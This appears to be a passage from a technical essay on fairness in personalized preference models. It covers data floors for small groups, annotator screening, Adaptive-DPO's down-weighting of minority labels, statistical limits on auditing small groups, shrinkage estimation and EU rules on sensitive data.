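This can't hold for every group. If a group has no examples, its weights on the shared features never enter the training objective, so all possible weights fit the data equally well. More examples from other groups would improve the features but would not show which of them this group cares about.

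The proof, in the extended version, starts with a sum of errors over all groups and then replaces that sum with a single group's error. This step is valid only if every group has the same error. Without this step, the proof limits only the average squared error across all examples, to about d/N. A group that supplies n of the N examples could then have a squared error of up to (d/N)/(n/N) = d/n, the same rate as a group learning alone. The two-part bound from statistical theory is tighter, but it still has a term that depends on the group's own examples.

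The experiments don't support the lemma either. They used two groups and at least two shared features, so each group could have its own feature. The best possible fit would then be the same as with separate models. The measured gains probably come from how training proceeds. A few passes through the data adjust the shared layer mostly to suit the majority. This also shifts the minority's scores, which helps when the two groups' tastes overlap.

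### Dividing a labeling budget

If a group's own examples matter, a developer has to decide how many to buy from each group. Rolf and colleagues model a group's error as

error ≈ σ²/n^p + τ²/N^q + δ

The first term shrinks as the group supplies more examples, and the second shrinks as the total number of examples grows. σ and τ set the size of these terms, and p and q set how fast they shrink. δ is the error that remains no matter how much data there is. In the experiments, nearly all of the improvement on a set of animal and vehicle photographs came from a group's own examples, while for book reviews, course records and census data, the total number of examples mattered a good deal.

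From this formula they derived the mix that minimizes average error over the whole population. If p is 1 and σ is the same for all groups, each group's share of the data should be proportional to the square root of its share of the population. Small groups should therefore be overrepresented even if the developer cares only about the average.

Take a budget of 1,000 pairs and three groups that make up 95%, 4% and 1% of the population. Assume the shared features are accurate and each group has five weights to fit, so its squared error is 5/n.

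| Rule | Pairs from each group | Error, 95% group | Error, 1% group | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 950, 40, 10 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.015 |
| At least 5% each | 900, 50, 50 | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| At least 80 each | 840, 80, 80 | 0.006 | 0.06 | 0.009 |
| Square root | 765, 157, 78 | 0.007 | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| Equal | 334, 333, 333 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

A minimum of 80 pairs cuts the smallest group's error from 0.50 to 0.06 and raises the largest group's by less than 0.001. An equal split gives the lowest error for the worst-off group, but its average error is no lower than with proportional sampling.

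A minimum count suits a very small group better than a minimum share because the group's error depends on n, the number of pairs from that group. If the budget fell to 200 pairs, a 5% share would be 10 pairs, and the group's error would be back at 0.50. If the budget grew to 100,000, the same share would require 5,000 pairs, possibly from a group with only a few hundred members. A 5% minimum is also impossible with more than 20 groups. A count of 80 gives the same accuracy whatever the total, provided the model has a part specific to the group. In a generic model, 80 pairs out of 100,000 would have practically no influence.

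A minimum of this size does not remove the residual error that occurs when the shared features cannot express a group's preference. Rolf and colleagues similarly argue that when a model suits the majority but fits a small group badly, following the formula may lead to collecting ever more data from that group when the remedy is a better model.

### Choosing the next example

The table assumes that the developer knows how quickly each group's error falls. With adaptive sampling, the developer tries to learn this while collecting data. In *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (2020), each new example comes from whichever group the current model serves worst. For convex models such as logistic regression, this method provably approaches the lowest possible error for the worst-off group. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) divides a fixed number of samples among groups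 in a similar way but also allows for uncertainty, so a group with few examples gets more if its true error might be high.

Another option is to run a small pilot first. Rolf and colleagues took 2,500 reviews from each of two book genres, fitted their error formula to them and used it to choose the mix for a larger sample. The worst-served genre did better than under an equal or proportional split, and average error did not rise. But when they repeated the exercise with ten different pilots, the recommended share for one genre in a sample of 40,000 ranged from almost nothing to 82%. A pilot with 20 pairs from a small group would be far less reliable, so a fixed minimum count is a safer starting point.

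### The burden on a small group

*Representation Bias in Data* (2022) notes that examples from rarer groups cost more to collect. A recruiter who approaches people at random has to screen about 100 to find one member of a group that makes up 1% of the population.

Once members of a small group are found, each may have to do a lot of work. In PRISM, eight Indigenous participants supplied an estimated 43 of 8,011 conversations. Raising their share to 5% would take about 400 conversations, or 50 from each person. Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted collection can also subject a group to undue surveillance or bypass its members' consent.

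The extra work also brings diminishing returns, because one person's conversations resemble each other. If their correlation is 0.1, the usual correction for clustering makes the 43 conversations worth about 30 independent ones, and the 400 worth about 68. The total could never be worth more than 80, however many conversations these eight people held. The extra conversations would help a model fit these eight individuals, but a developer would need to recruit more Indigenous people to learn about the group in general. A floor should therefore set a minimum number of people as well as a minimum number of pairs.

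### Which groups get a floor?

A developer can't set a minimum for every possible group. Five attributes with four categories each produce 1,024 combinations, and requiring 80 pairs for each would take 81,920. Many of these pairs would help little, because a generic model already serves small groups with average tastes, such as the twelve airline pilots.

It would make more sense to set minimums for groups whose preferences differ from the average, but a developer needs data from a group to know whether its preferences differ. The developer could collect a modest number of preference pairs from many groups, then collect more from the groups whose preferences the model predicts badly. Someone would still have to decide which groups to include in the first round.

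MaxMin-RLHF avoids demographic labels by sorting people into clusters based on their choices, but the developer has to set the number of clusters in advance. With two clusters and three tastes, people with the rarest taste will be put in a cluster with others who don't share it. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, the sorting was correct after four rounds, but there were exactly two tastes, with 30 training users for each.

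### Tokenism

Another objection is that floors let developers claim to have included a group without giving it any say. This is fair when a minimum count is combined with a generic model that still follows the majority, because the minority has done more work and the model serves it no better.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that it is self-defeating to recruit annotators for their different experiences of harm and then average their judgments together. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the developer's own judgments to new cases, provide evidence about facts or about what people think, or exercise some authority over the system as representatives of the public. Minimum representation has no purpose in the first role. For evidence about public opinion, annotators should roughly mirror the population, or the developer should correct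 for the difference. In the third role, the developer also has to accept judgments it disagrees with. Coyne warns that a company can appear to hand over responsibility to representative annotators while keeping control itself.

Jury learning, a 2022 method that Coyne discusses, is one way to give a group actual influence. It models each annotator separately and lets the developer set each group's share of a simulated jury. This applies minimum representation to the decision rather than the training data, although a minority of jurors can still lose every vote.

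Developers can also test for tokenism by training the model with and without a group's examples. If the model's accuracy for that group doesn't change, those examples made no measurable difference.

### Practices that work against floors

A minimum level of representation achieves little if a later step removes the people or choices it was meant to include. OpenAI tended to reject prospective annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, if they agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Coyne considers this coherent because OpenAI said it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences. The same rule would be self-defeating for a developer trying to learn what the public thinks.

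Suppose a prospective annotator agrees with the researchers on 85% of ordinary questions but only 20% of questions where the annotator's group has a different view. If a tenth of the screening questions are ones where the group differs, the annotator agrees 78.5% of the time and passes. If a fifth are, agreement falls to 72% and the annotator fails. Including more questions on contested subjects therefore excludes more of the people whose views on those subjects are missing from the data. Anthropic, by contrast, did not filter annotators by agreement in its early work on helpful and harmless assistants.

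Other methods keep the annotators but give less weight to their unusual choices. *When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adaptive-DPO, a method for models that generate images. It gives less weight to minority labels, which the paper defines as including both mistakes and "valid but niche preferences". For each recorded choice, the method multiplies how improbable the choice is under several saved versions of the model by how much those versions disagree. The choice's weight is 1/(1 + k·u), where u is that product and k is a constant, so the weight shrinks as u grows.

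For example, suppose 20% of people prefer the second of two images, and the model gives their choice a probability of 0.2. If k times the disagreement term equals 1, each minority choice gets a weight of 0.56, while each majority choice gets 0.83. The minority's influence falls from 20% to 14%, the opposite of what a minimum weight would do.

Zhang and colleagues had good reason to worry about labeling mistakes. When they reversed a random 20% of the labels, ordinary training lost about half of its benefit on one measure of image quality. But random reversals resemble careless annotators' errors, and they acknowledge that real minority choices follow different patterns. Their quality measures are also models of pooled human preferences, so a loss to people with unusual tastes would hardly show up.

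If developers know who made each choice, they can often separate mistakes from tastes, because a taste recurs in the same person's choices while careless errors are scattered. If someone makes random errors 20% of the time, the chance that errors alone would lead them to reject the majority's favourite in nine out of ten similar pairs is about four in a million. Adaptive-DPO doesn't use this information. The "annotators" in its two terms, intra-annotator confidence and inter-annotator stability, are saved versions of the model.

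## What an audit of a small group can and cannot show

A developer who borrows from other groups, collects more examples or trains for the worst-served group still has to check whether small groups end up better off. This check needs test data from those groups, and the groups with the fewest training examples usually have the fewest test examples too. A few hundred preference pairs can reveal a large loss but can rarely establish a gain or loss of one or two points.

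### Two conditions for fair use

*When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) proposes a standard called fair use for models that use personal information. On average, each group should do no worse with the personalized model than with a generic one, and no worse than if the model treated its members as some other group. A patient who gives a clinic's model their age and sex should not get a less accurate prediction as a result, and should have no reason to lie about either.

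Checking both conditions takes only one additional model, the generic baseline. The first condition requires one comparison per group, and the second requires one for every ordered pair of groups. Eight groups would therefore require 8 + 56 = 64 comparisons. The standard correction for multiple tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0008, and few small groups would have enough data for a result to meet it.

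In one example, researchers trained a model to screen 1,152 patients for sleep apnea. Adding age group and sex lowered the overall error on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised the error for men under 30 from 23.9% to 26.7%. There were only 49 men under 30, so the increase amounts to one or two patients. The error for women over 60 also rose by 2.6 points, or about three patients out of 123.

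An invented example shows how such losses arise. Suppose that all 25 young men and all 25 older women have a disease, and none of the 24 young women or 27 older men do. A simple model adds one amount to the risk score for a patient's sex and another for age, so it can't represent this pattern. It makes the fewest errors by predicting the disease for everyone except older men, which is wrong for all 24 young women. A generic model that predicts the disease for nobody makes 50 errors, none of them for young women. Personalization cuts total errors from 50 to 24 but makes predictions worse for young women. They would also get correct predictions if they claimed to be older men, so the model violates both conditions.

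In few-example personalization, the model learns from a person's recorded choices and may never receive a group label. An auditor can still apply the first condition by sorting the results into groups afterwards. To apply the second, the auditor can give the model another person's choices and see whether its predictions get worse. Eldagla and colleagues ran this kind of test when they compared people's own weights with a stranger's.

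### The benefit of personalization

Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, turn the first condition into a single number, the benefit of personalization:

benefit = the minimum, over all groups, of (generic model's error − personalized model's error)

A negative value means that at least one group would have been better off with the generic model. The researchers calculated it for a model that uses census records (the UCI Adult dataset) to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Adding sex, race and immigration status reduced the overall error on the audit data from 19.5% to 19.3%. But for a group of 667 non-white men, the error rose from 21.6% to 24.4%, so the benefit of personalization was −2.8 points. Six of the eight groups lost accuracy, but the overall error fell because the other two made up 65% of the data.

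Reporting the lowest group's benefit prevents a large group's gains from hiding a small group's losses, but makes the result sensitive to noise. Suppose personalization makes no difference to any of eight groups, and each group's measured benefit has a standard error of 1 point. The lowest of the eight results will still average about −1.4 points. When groups differ in size, the lowest result often comes from a small group simply because its estimate is noisier. In the census example, the same group of men also lost 2.0 points on the training data, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

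The measure also misses a group that both models serve badly, so an audit has to report each group's accuracy and how it compares with the majority's as well.

### How many people it takes to verify a gain

To verify that personalization helps everyone, an auditor has to tell whether every group gains at least some amount ε or at least one group gains nothing. A test can fail by approving a model that doesn't help at least one group or by rejecting one that helps them all. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measure a test's error as the average of these two failure rates, so a coin toss has an error of 50%.

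They proved that for d groups of m people each, even the best test has, in the hardest case, an error of at least

1 − (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2) / √d

Every additional yes/no attribute doubles the number of groups and halves the number of people in each. With data on 8 billion people, 18 attributes leave about 30,500 people per group and 19 leave about 15,300. For a gain of 1 point, adding the 19th attribute raises the lower bound on error from 13% to 97%. The 97% makes sense as the sum of the two failure rates but not as their average, because a coin toss would have a lower average. If it is the sum, the average is at least 49%, about the same as a coin toss, so the conclusion still holds that data on everyone alive could not verify a 1-point gain for every group.

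Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, derive a tighter bound, which never exceeds 50%. It implies that for k yes/no attributes, a tolerated error of v and a gain of ε, each group needs at least

m ≥ log(4 · 2^k · (1 − 2v)² + 1) / log(1 + ε²)

people. For three attributes and a tolerated error of 5%, that is about 330 people per group for a 10-point gain, 1,320 for 5 points and 33,000 for 1 point. By the same formula, 17 attributes would already be too many for a dataset of 8 billion people. In an audit of few-example personalization, k is the number of attributes that define the groups, whether or not the model uses them.

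A test that meets this minimum can still be unreliable, because the formula only rules out sample sizes at which every test must fail too often in the hardest case. One simple test approves the model if every group's measured gain exceeds a fixed threshold. With eight groups of 1,320 people and a gain of 5 points, its error can still be about 37%, even with the best threshold. The table shows roughly how many people per group this test needs to reduce its error to 5%.

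| Gain to verify | Minimum from the formula | Simple test, models always disagree | Simple test, models disagree on 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 330 | 1,700 | 510 |
| 5 points | 1,320 | 6,800 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 33,000 | 170,000 | 51,000 |

The last two columns differ because only cases where the models disagree affect the comparison. If both models order a pair the same way, they are both right or both wrong. The formula assumes the hardest case, in which the two models disagree about everyone. Real models usually disagree much less often, so an auditor should report how often they disagree before deciding that a group is too small.

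These numbers refer to independent people, not to preference pairs, many of which may come from the same person.

### A hospital example

Cornelis and colleagues applied their method to intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, a hospital database. One model predicted whether a patient would stay longer than three days. The researchers added age and race to it and looked for a gain of at least 0.2 percentage points in every group.

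| Group | Patients | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| White, over 45 | 8,443 | +0.63 points |
| White, 18–45 | 1,146 | +0.44 points |
| Non-white, over 45 | 3,052 | −0.26 points |
| Non-white, 18–45 | 696 | −2.16 points |

Overall accuracy rose by 0.26 points. But any test of whether personalization helped or harmed would have an error above 40%, so Cornelis and colleagues concluded that the data could not show which, and that a hospital would probably keep the generic model.

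That conclusion applies to a threshold of 0.2 points, but a loss of 2 points is easier to detect. The personalized model made about 15 more errors than the generic one for the 696 younger non-white patients. A difference of 15 would be unlikely to arise by chance if the two models disagreed on 35 of these patients, but it easily could if they disagreed on 100. The published table doesn't include the number of disagreements.

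A second model predicted the length of stay itself. Personalization reduced the prediction error for all four groups, and the bound on a test's error was below 5%. Predicting a quantity can make testing easier because each patient's result shows how far off the model was, whereas a yes/no prediction is only right or wrong. But the smallest gain was 0.0021 on the paper's scale, barely above the required 0.002. The paper's rule accepts any estimate above the threshold without allowing for sampling error, so passing it is weak evidence that every group gained.

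For preference models, losses can be much larger than these. In the PAFO experiment, GPO's accuracy on the minority's 300 test pairs was 23 points lower than the generic model's. If the pairs were independent, the standard error of that difference would be only about 4 points, even if the two models had disagreed on half of the pairs. An audit of 300 pairs could therefore have detected this loss, but it could not have verified a gain of 1 point.

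### When no result would be conclusive

Some groups are so small that even the worst possible treatment would not be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how small for yes/no decisions. If a system refuses 90% of all applicants, a test can detect discrimination against a group only if it has at least 35 members and all of them are refused. At that size, the chance that a system treating the group like everyone else would refuse every member falls to about 2.5%.

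An audit can give a clear result for a smaller group when the refusal rate is lower. If the system refuses 30% of applicants, six refusals in a group of ten are enough. Likewise, if a reward model misorders 30% of everyone's preference pairs, six misordered pairs out of ten from a small group are enough.

Ferrara and colleagues use ordinary confidence intervals for large groups and Bayesian intervals for small ones. Suppose a model gets all five of a group's test pairs wrong. The ordinary formula gives an accuracy of 0% with an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that five pairs are enough to be certain. If we assume before the test that every accuracy is equally likely, the Bayesian interval runs from 0.4% to 46%. This interval is wide, but it indicates that the model probably does worse than guessing for this group.

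In experiments on criminal records and census data, Ferrara and colleagues compared their method with a common rule that flags any gap above 10 points. For one small group, the rule flagged discrimination in about half of the random splits of the data, while their method never did. For some large groups, the rule missed smaller gaps that were statistically clear. Ferrara's later thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), describes the limit as the smallest disparity an audit can detect in a group of a given size.

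Significance tests put small groups at a disadvantage. A loss of 1 point can be significant for a group of 100,000, while a loss of 20 points may not be for a group of 15. If developers act only on significant results, they will mostly fix problems for large groups. For a small group, the confidence interval is more useful than the test result because it shows the range of losses consistent with the data.

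### Borrowing to measure performance

Borrowing data from other groups can make measurements more precise, just as it can improve preference estimates. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) tested this on hospital records of diabetes patients in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. An audit sample of 5,000 included 620 women over 80, only six of whom were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 groups defined by age, sex and race had fewer than 25 patients.

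Their method, structured regression, works as follows:

1. Measure the model's performance separately for each group.
2. Fit a regression that predicts these results from age, sex and race, and from relevant facts such as earlier hospital visits. Include a separate term for each group, so that the regression can reproduce any pattern.
3. Give more weight to groups with more patients, since their results are less noisy.
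4. Penalize large coefficients, so that a group's own term matters only if the data support it.

An estimate for older Hispanic women can then use data from other older patients, other women and other Hispanic patients. The method returns each group's separate result if there is no penalty and gives every group the same value if the penalty is very large. Herlihy and colleagues choose the penalty by testing how well the regression predicts data left out of the fit.

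For groups of 25 or fewer, the estimates were much closer to the truth than separate measurements. The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Narrowing an interval by 20% would otherwise take about 56% more data, so the gain is useful, but it can't make an estimate for a group of six as precise as one for a group of 600. Two standard shrinkage methods, James–Stein and empirical Bayes, gave about equally accurate estimates.

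The researchers found no detectable differences between groups in how often the model missed patients who later returned to hospital. The intervals were too wide for any firm conclusion, so the researchers didn't take this to mean that the model served all groups equally well.

Statisticians use similar methods in clinical trials. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) covers trials with about 10 to 30 subgroups and distinguishes methods that borrow information within one attribute at a time from those that fit all attributes together.

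### How borrowing can hide a gap

Borrowing assumes that a group probably resembles the others, but an audit is meant to test that. Suppose a reward model orders about 75% of pairs correctly for most groups, with a standard deviation of 5 points between groups, but only 45% for one group with 20 test pairs. The shrinkage formula gives the group's own result a weight of 0.17, so the estimate averages 70%, and a 30-point gap looks like a 5-point gap. The usual interval around the estimate runs from about 61% to 79%, which excludes the true 45%. An interval from the group's own 20 pairs would run from 23% to 67%, which is wide but entirely below 75%.

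Herlihy and colleagues' own results include a milder example. They measured how many words five commercial speech-recognition systems got wrong, and their method pulled the estimated error rates for Black men (the worst served) and white women (the best served) towards the average. With 105 speakers, this may well have made the estimates more accurate, but it also made the disparity look smaller.

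In *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, Yavuz and Kaplan (2026) tested whether more flexible borrowing avoids the problem. They simulated a US mathematics test scored from 0 to 500, then estimated average scores for small racial groups in different states. The standard method assumes that race and other characteristics affect scores by the same amount in every state. Their adaptive method lets each effect vary by state and borrows less for effects that vary more.

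When the states differed substantially, the standard method's 95% intervals contained the true average 50% of the time, compared with 93% for the adaptive method. Asian students in Alaska, with about 26 in each sample, were an extreme case. For them, the standard method was off by 18.6 points on average and its intervals contained the true average 2% of the time, compared with 6.8 points and 95% for the adaptive method.

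For groups of three students or fewer, the adaptive method had an average error of 22 points, compared with 8 for the standard method. But the simulation set these groups' true averages near the overall average, which favours borrowing heavily from other groups' data. The adaptive method better reflected the limits of the data, although in this simulation its intervals were no more precise than those from each group's own data alone.

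Auditors can borrow from other groups more safely by pooling only the estimate of how noisy the results are, because this doesn't pull an outlying group's result towards the other groups' results. Herlihy and colleagues found that intervals based on each small group's own variability were too narrow. When they estimated the variability from all groups together but left each group's average alone, the intervals had the right width.

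### Rules that leave small groups out

Many organizations don't report results for small groups. The main US school assessment reports results only for groups of at least 62 students. Yavuz and Kaplan report that this rule has left American Indian and Alaska Native students without a published result in more than 40 states in some years. The rule prevents people from reading too much into noisy averages, but it also hides the groups the authorities know least about.

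New York City has a similar rule, Local Law 144, which since July 2023 has required employers to publish an audit of certain automated tools they use for hiring or promotion. The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most often selected group. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits cover only race and gender, so they provide no information about disability or religion. After public comments, the city allowed auditors to exclude from the impact ratios any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, according to NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023).

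According to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Notice of Adoption for NYC Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*, the auditor must justify the exclusion and still publish the group's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate. Readers can therefore calculate the missing ratio themselves.

A percentage is a poor measure of whether a group is too small to audit. Among a million applicants, the 2% rule would let an auditor exclude a group of 19,000, which is large enough for a precise estimate. Among 200 applicants, the auditor would have to include a group of five, which is 2.5% of the data. If PRISM's 1,500 participants were the applicants, the auditor could exclude the non-binary, Arab, Buddhist and Indigenous participants but not the 31 Muslims, who make up 2.1%.

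Merging small groups into an "other" category can hide opposite effects on them. If personalization raises accuracy by 10 points for one group and lowers it by 10 for another of the same size, the average change is zero.

Privacy is a separate reason to withhold a result. If a company reports that all four Indigenous employees in an office rejected an assistant's answers, their colleagues learn what each of them chose. Reporting an interval doesn't prevent this, and neither does deleting the group's row from a table if readers can recover it by subtracting the other groups from the total. Adding noise protects people better, but it can obscure the result for a very small group. A developer could instead show the exact results to an outside auditor in confidence and publish only a general description. Whatever the reason for withholding a number, the public report should name the group and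 explain why its result is missing, so that readers don't take the gap as evidence that the group is served equally well.

### Collecting sensitive data under EU law

An auditor can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. In the European Union, ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are special categories of personal data, which organizations may process only on limited grounds. Age and sex are not special categories, so EU law makes it easier to check how well a model serves older women than how well it serves disabled people or Muslims.

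The EU relaxed this restriction in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The AI Act had already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The new regulation extends this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The permission applies only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. A company that personalizes a general chatbot may therefore be able to rely on it, even if the chatbot is not high-risk.

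Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the main safeguards. Organizations must first consider non-sensitive or synthetic data. If they use sensitive data, they must replace names with codes, control access, limit sharing and delete the data in good time. Orrick also notes that the change doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias.

According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the permission applies only if anonymized or synthetic data can't achieve the same purpose. Developers can often make a good case that it can't, because synthetic users don't reveal preferences that nobody has recorded. The regulation covers biases that may affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, but it is less clear which gaps qualify. Worse medical answers for a religious minority probably would, but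 a chatbot that misjudges the group's preferred answer length might not. The duty to delete data also makes it harder to combine several years of results for a very small group.

### An audit for a personalized model

No published standard covers audits of few-example personalization. The following procedure combines the methods above with the evidence on small groups and rare preferences.

1. Choose the groups together with people who belong to them, before anyone sees the results. Ask which distinctions matter, which subjects to test and how large a loss would be serious. If auditors instead search 30 groups for a significant gap, they have a 79% chance of finding at least one by luck alone.
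2. Train a generic baseline with the same underlying model, data and effort as the personalized one. Otherwise a difference in architecture, like the one between GPO and the generic model in the PAFO experiment, could pass for an effect of personalization.
3. Collect new preference pairs on subjects that the group actually raises, from as many of its members as possible. Show each person a few pairs twice. If people repeat their choice 82% of the time, they probably pick the answer they prefer about 90% of the time, so no model can be expected to exceed 90%.
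4. Measure accuracy after 0, 5, 20 and 80 examples from each user, as far as the data allow. Also sort users by how many others share their preferences, as PAFO's support rate does. If a group's accuracy levels off at a low value, more examples are unlikely to help.
5. For each group, report accuracy under both models, the difference between them and the gap to the majority, all with intervals. If the audit uses borrowing, print the group's own result beside the adjusted one.
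6. State the smallest loss that the audit could reliably have detected in each group.
7. Interview members of the group where the intervals are too wide to support a decision.

The intervals have to account for several pairs coming from the same person. Herlihy and colleagues' speech data contained 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When they treated the recordings as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender combined to produce errors beyond their separate effects, but that evidence disappeared when they averaged each speaker's recordings.

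For example, suppose that the 12 Buddhist participants in PRISM each judged 20 new pairs. If results for the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 240 pairs provide about as much information as 83 independent ones. If the two models disagree on 30% of pairs, the confidence interval for the difference in accuracy is about 12 points either way. The audit would have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 17 points, but would usually miss a loss of 5 points. With 60 people, the loss it could detect with the same probability would fall to between 7 and 8 points. With only the original 12 people, it would not fall below about 14 points, however many pairs they judged.

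Interviews can answer questions that don't require a large sample, though they can't make these estimates more precise. One person can show that an assistant keeps suggesting recipes with alcohol after several corrections. A developer can reproduce and fix that fault without knowing how common it is in the group. Interviews can also reveal cases where both answers in a pair were unacceptable. If the developer still can't tell whether personalization helps the group, its members can at least choose between the personalized and generic models themselves.
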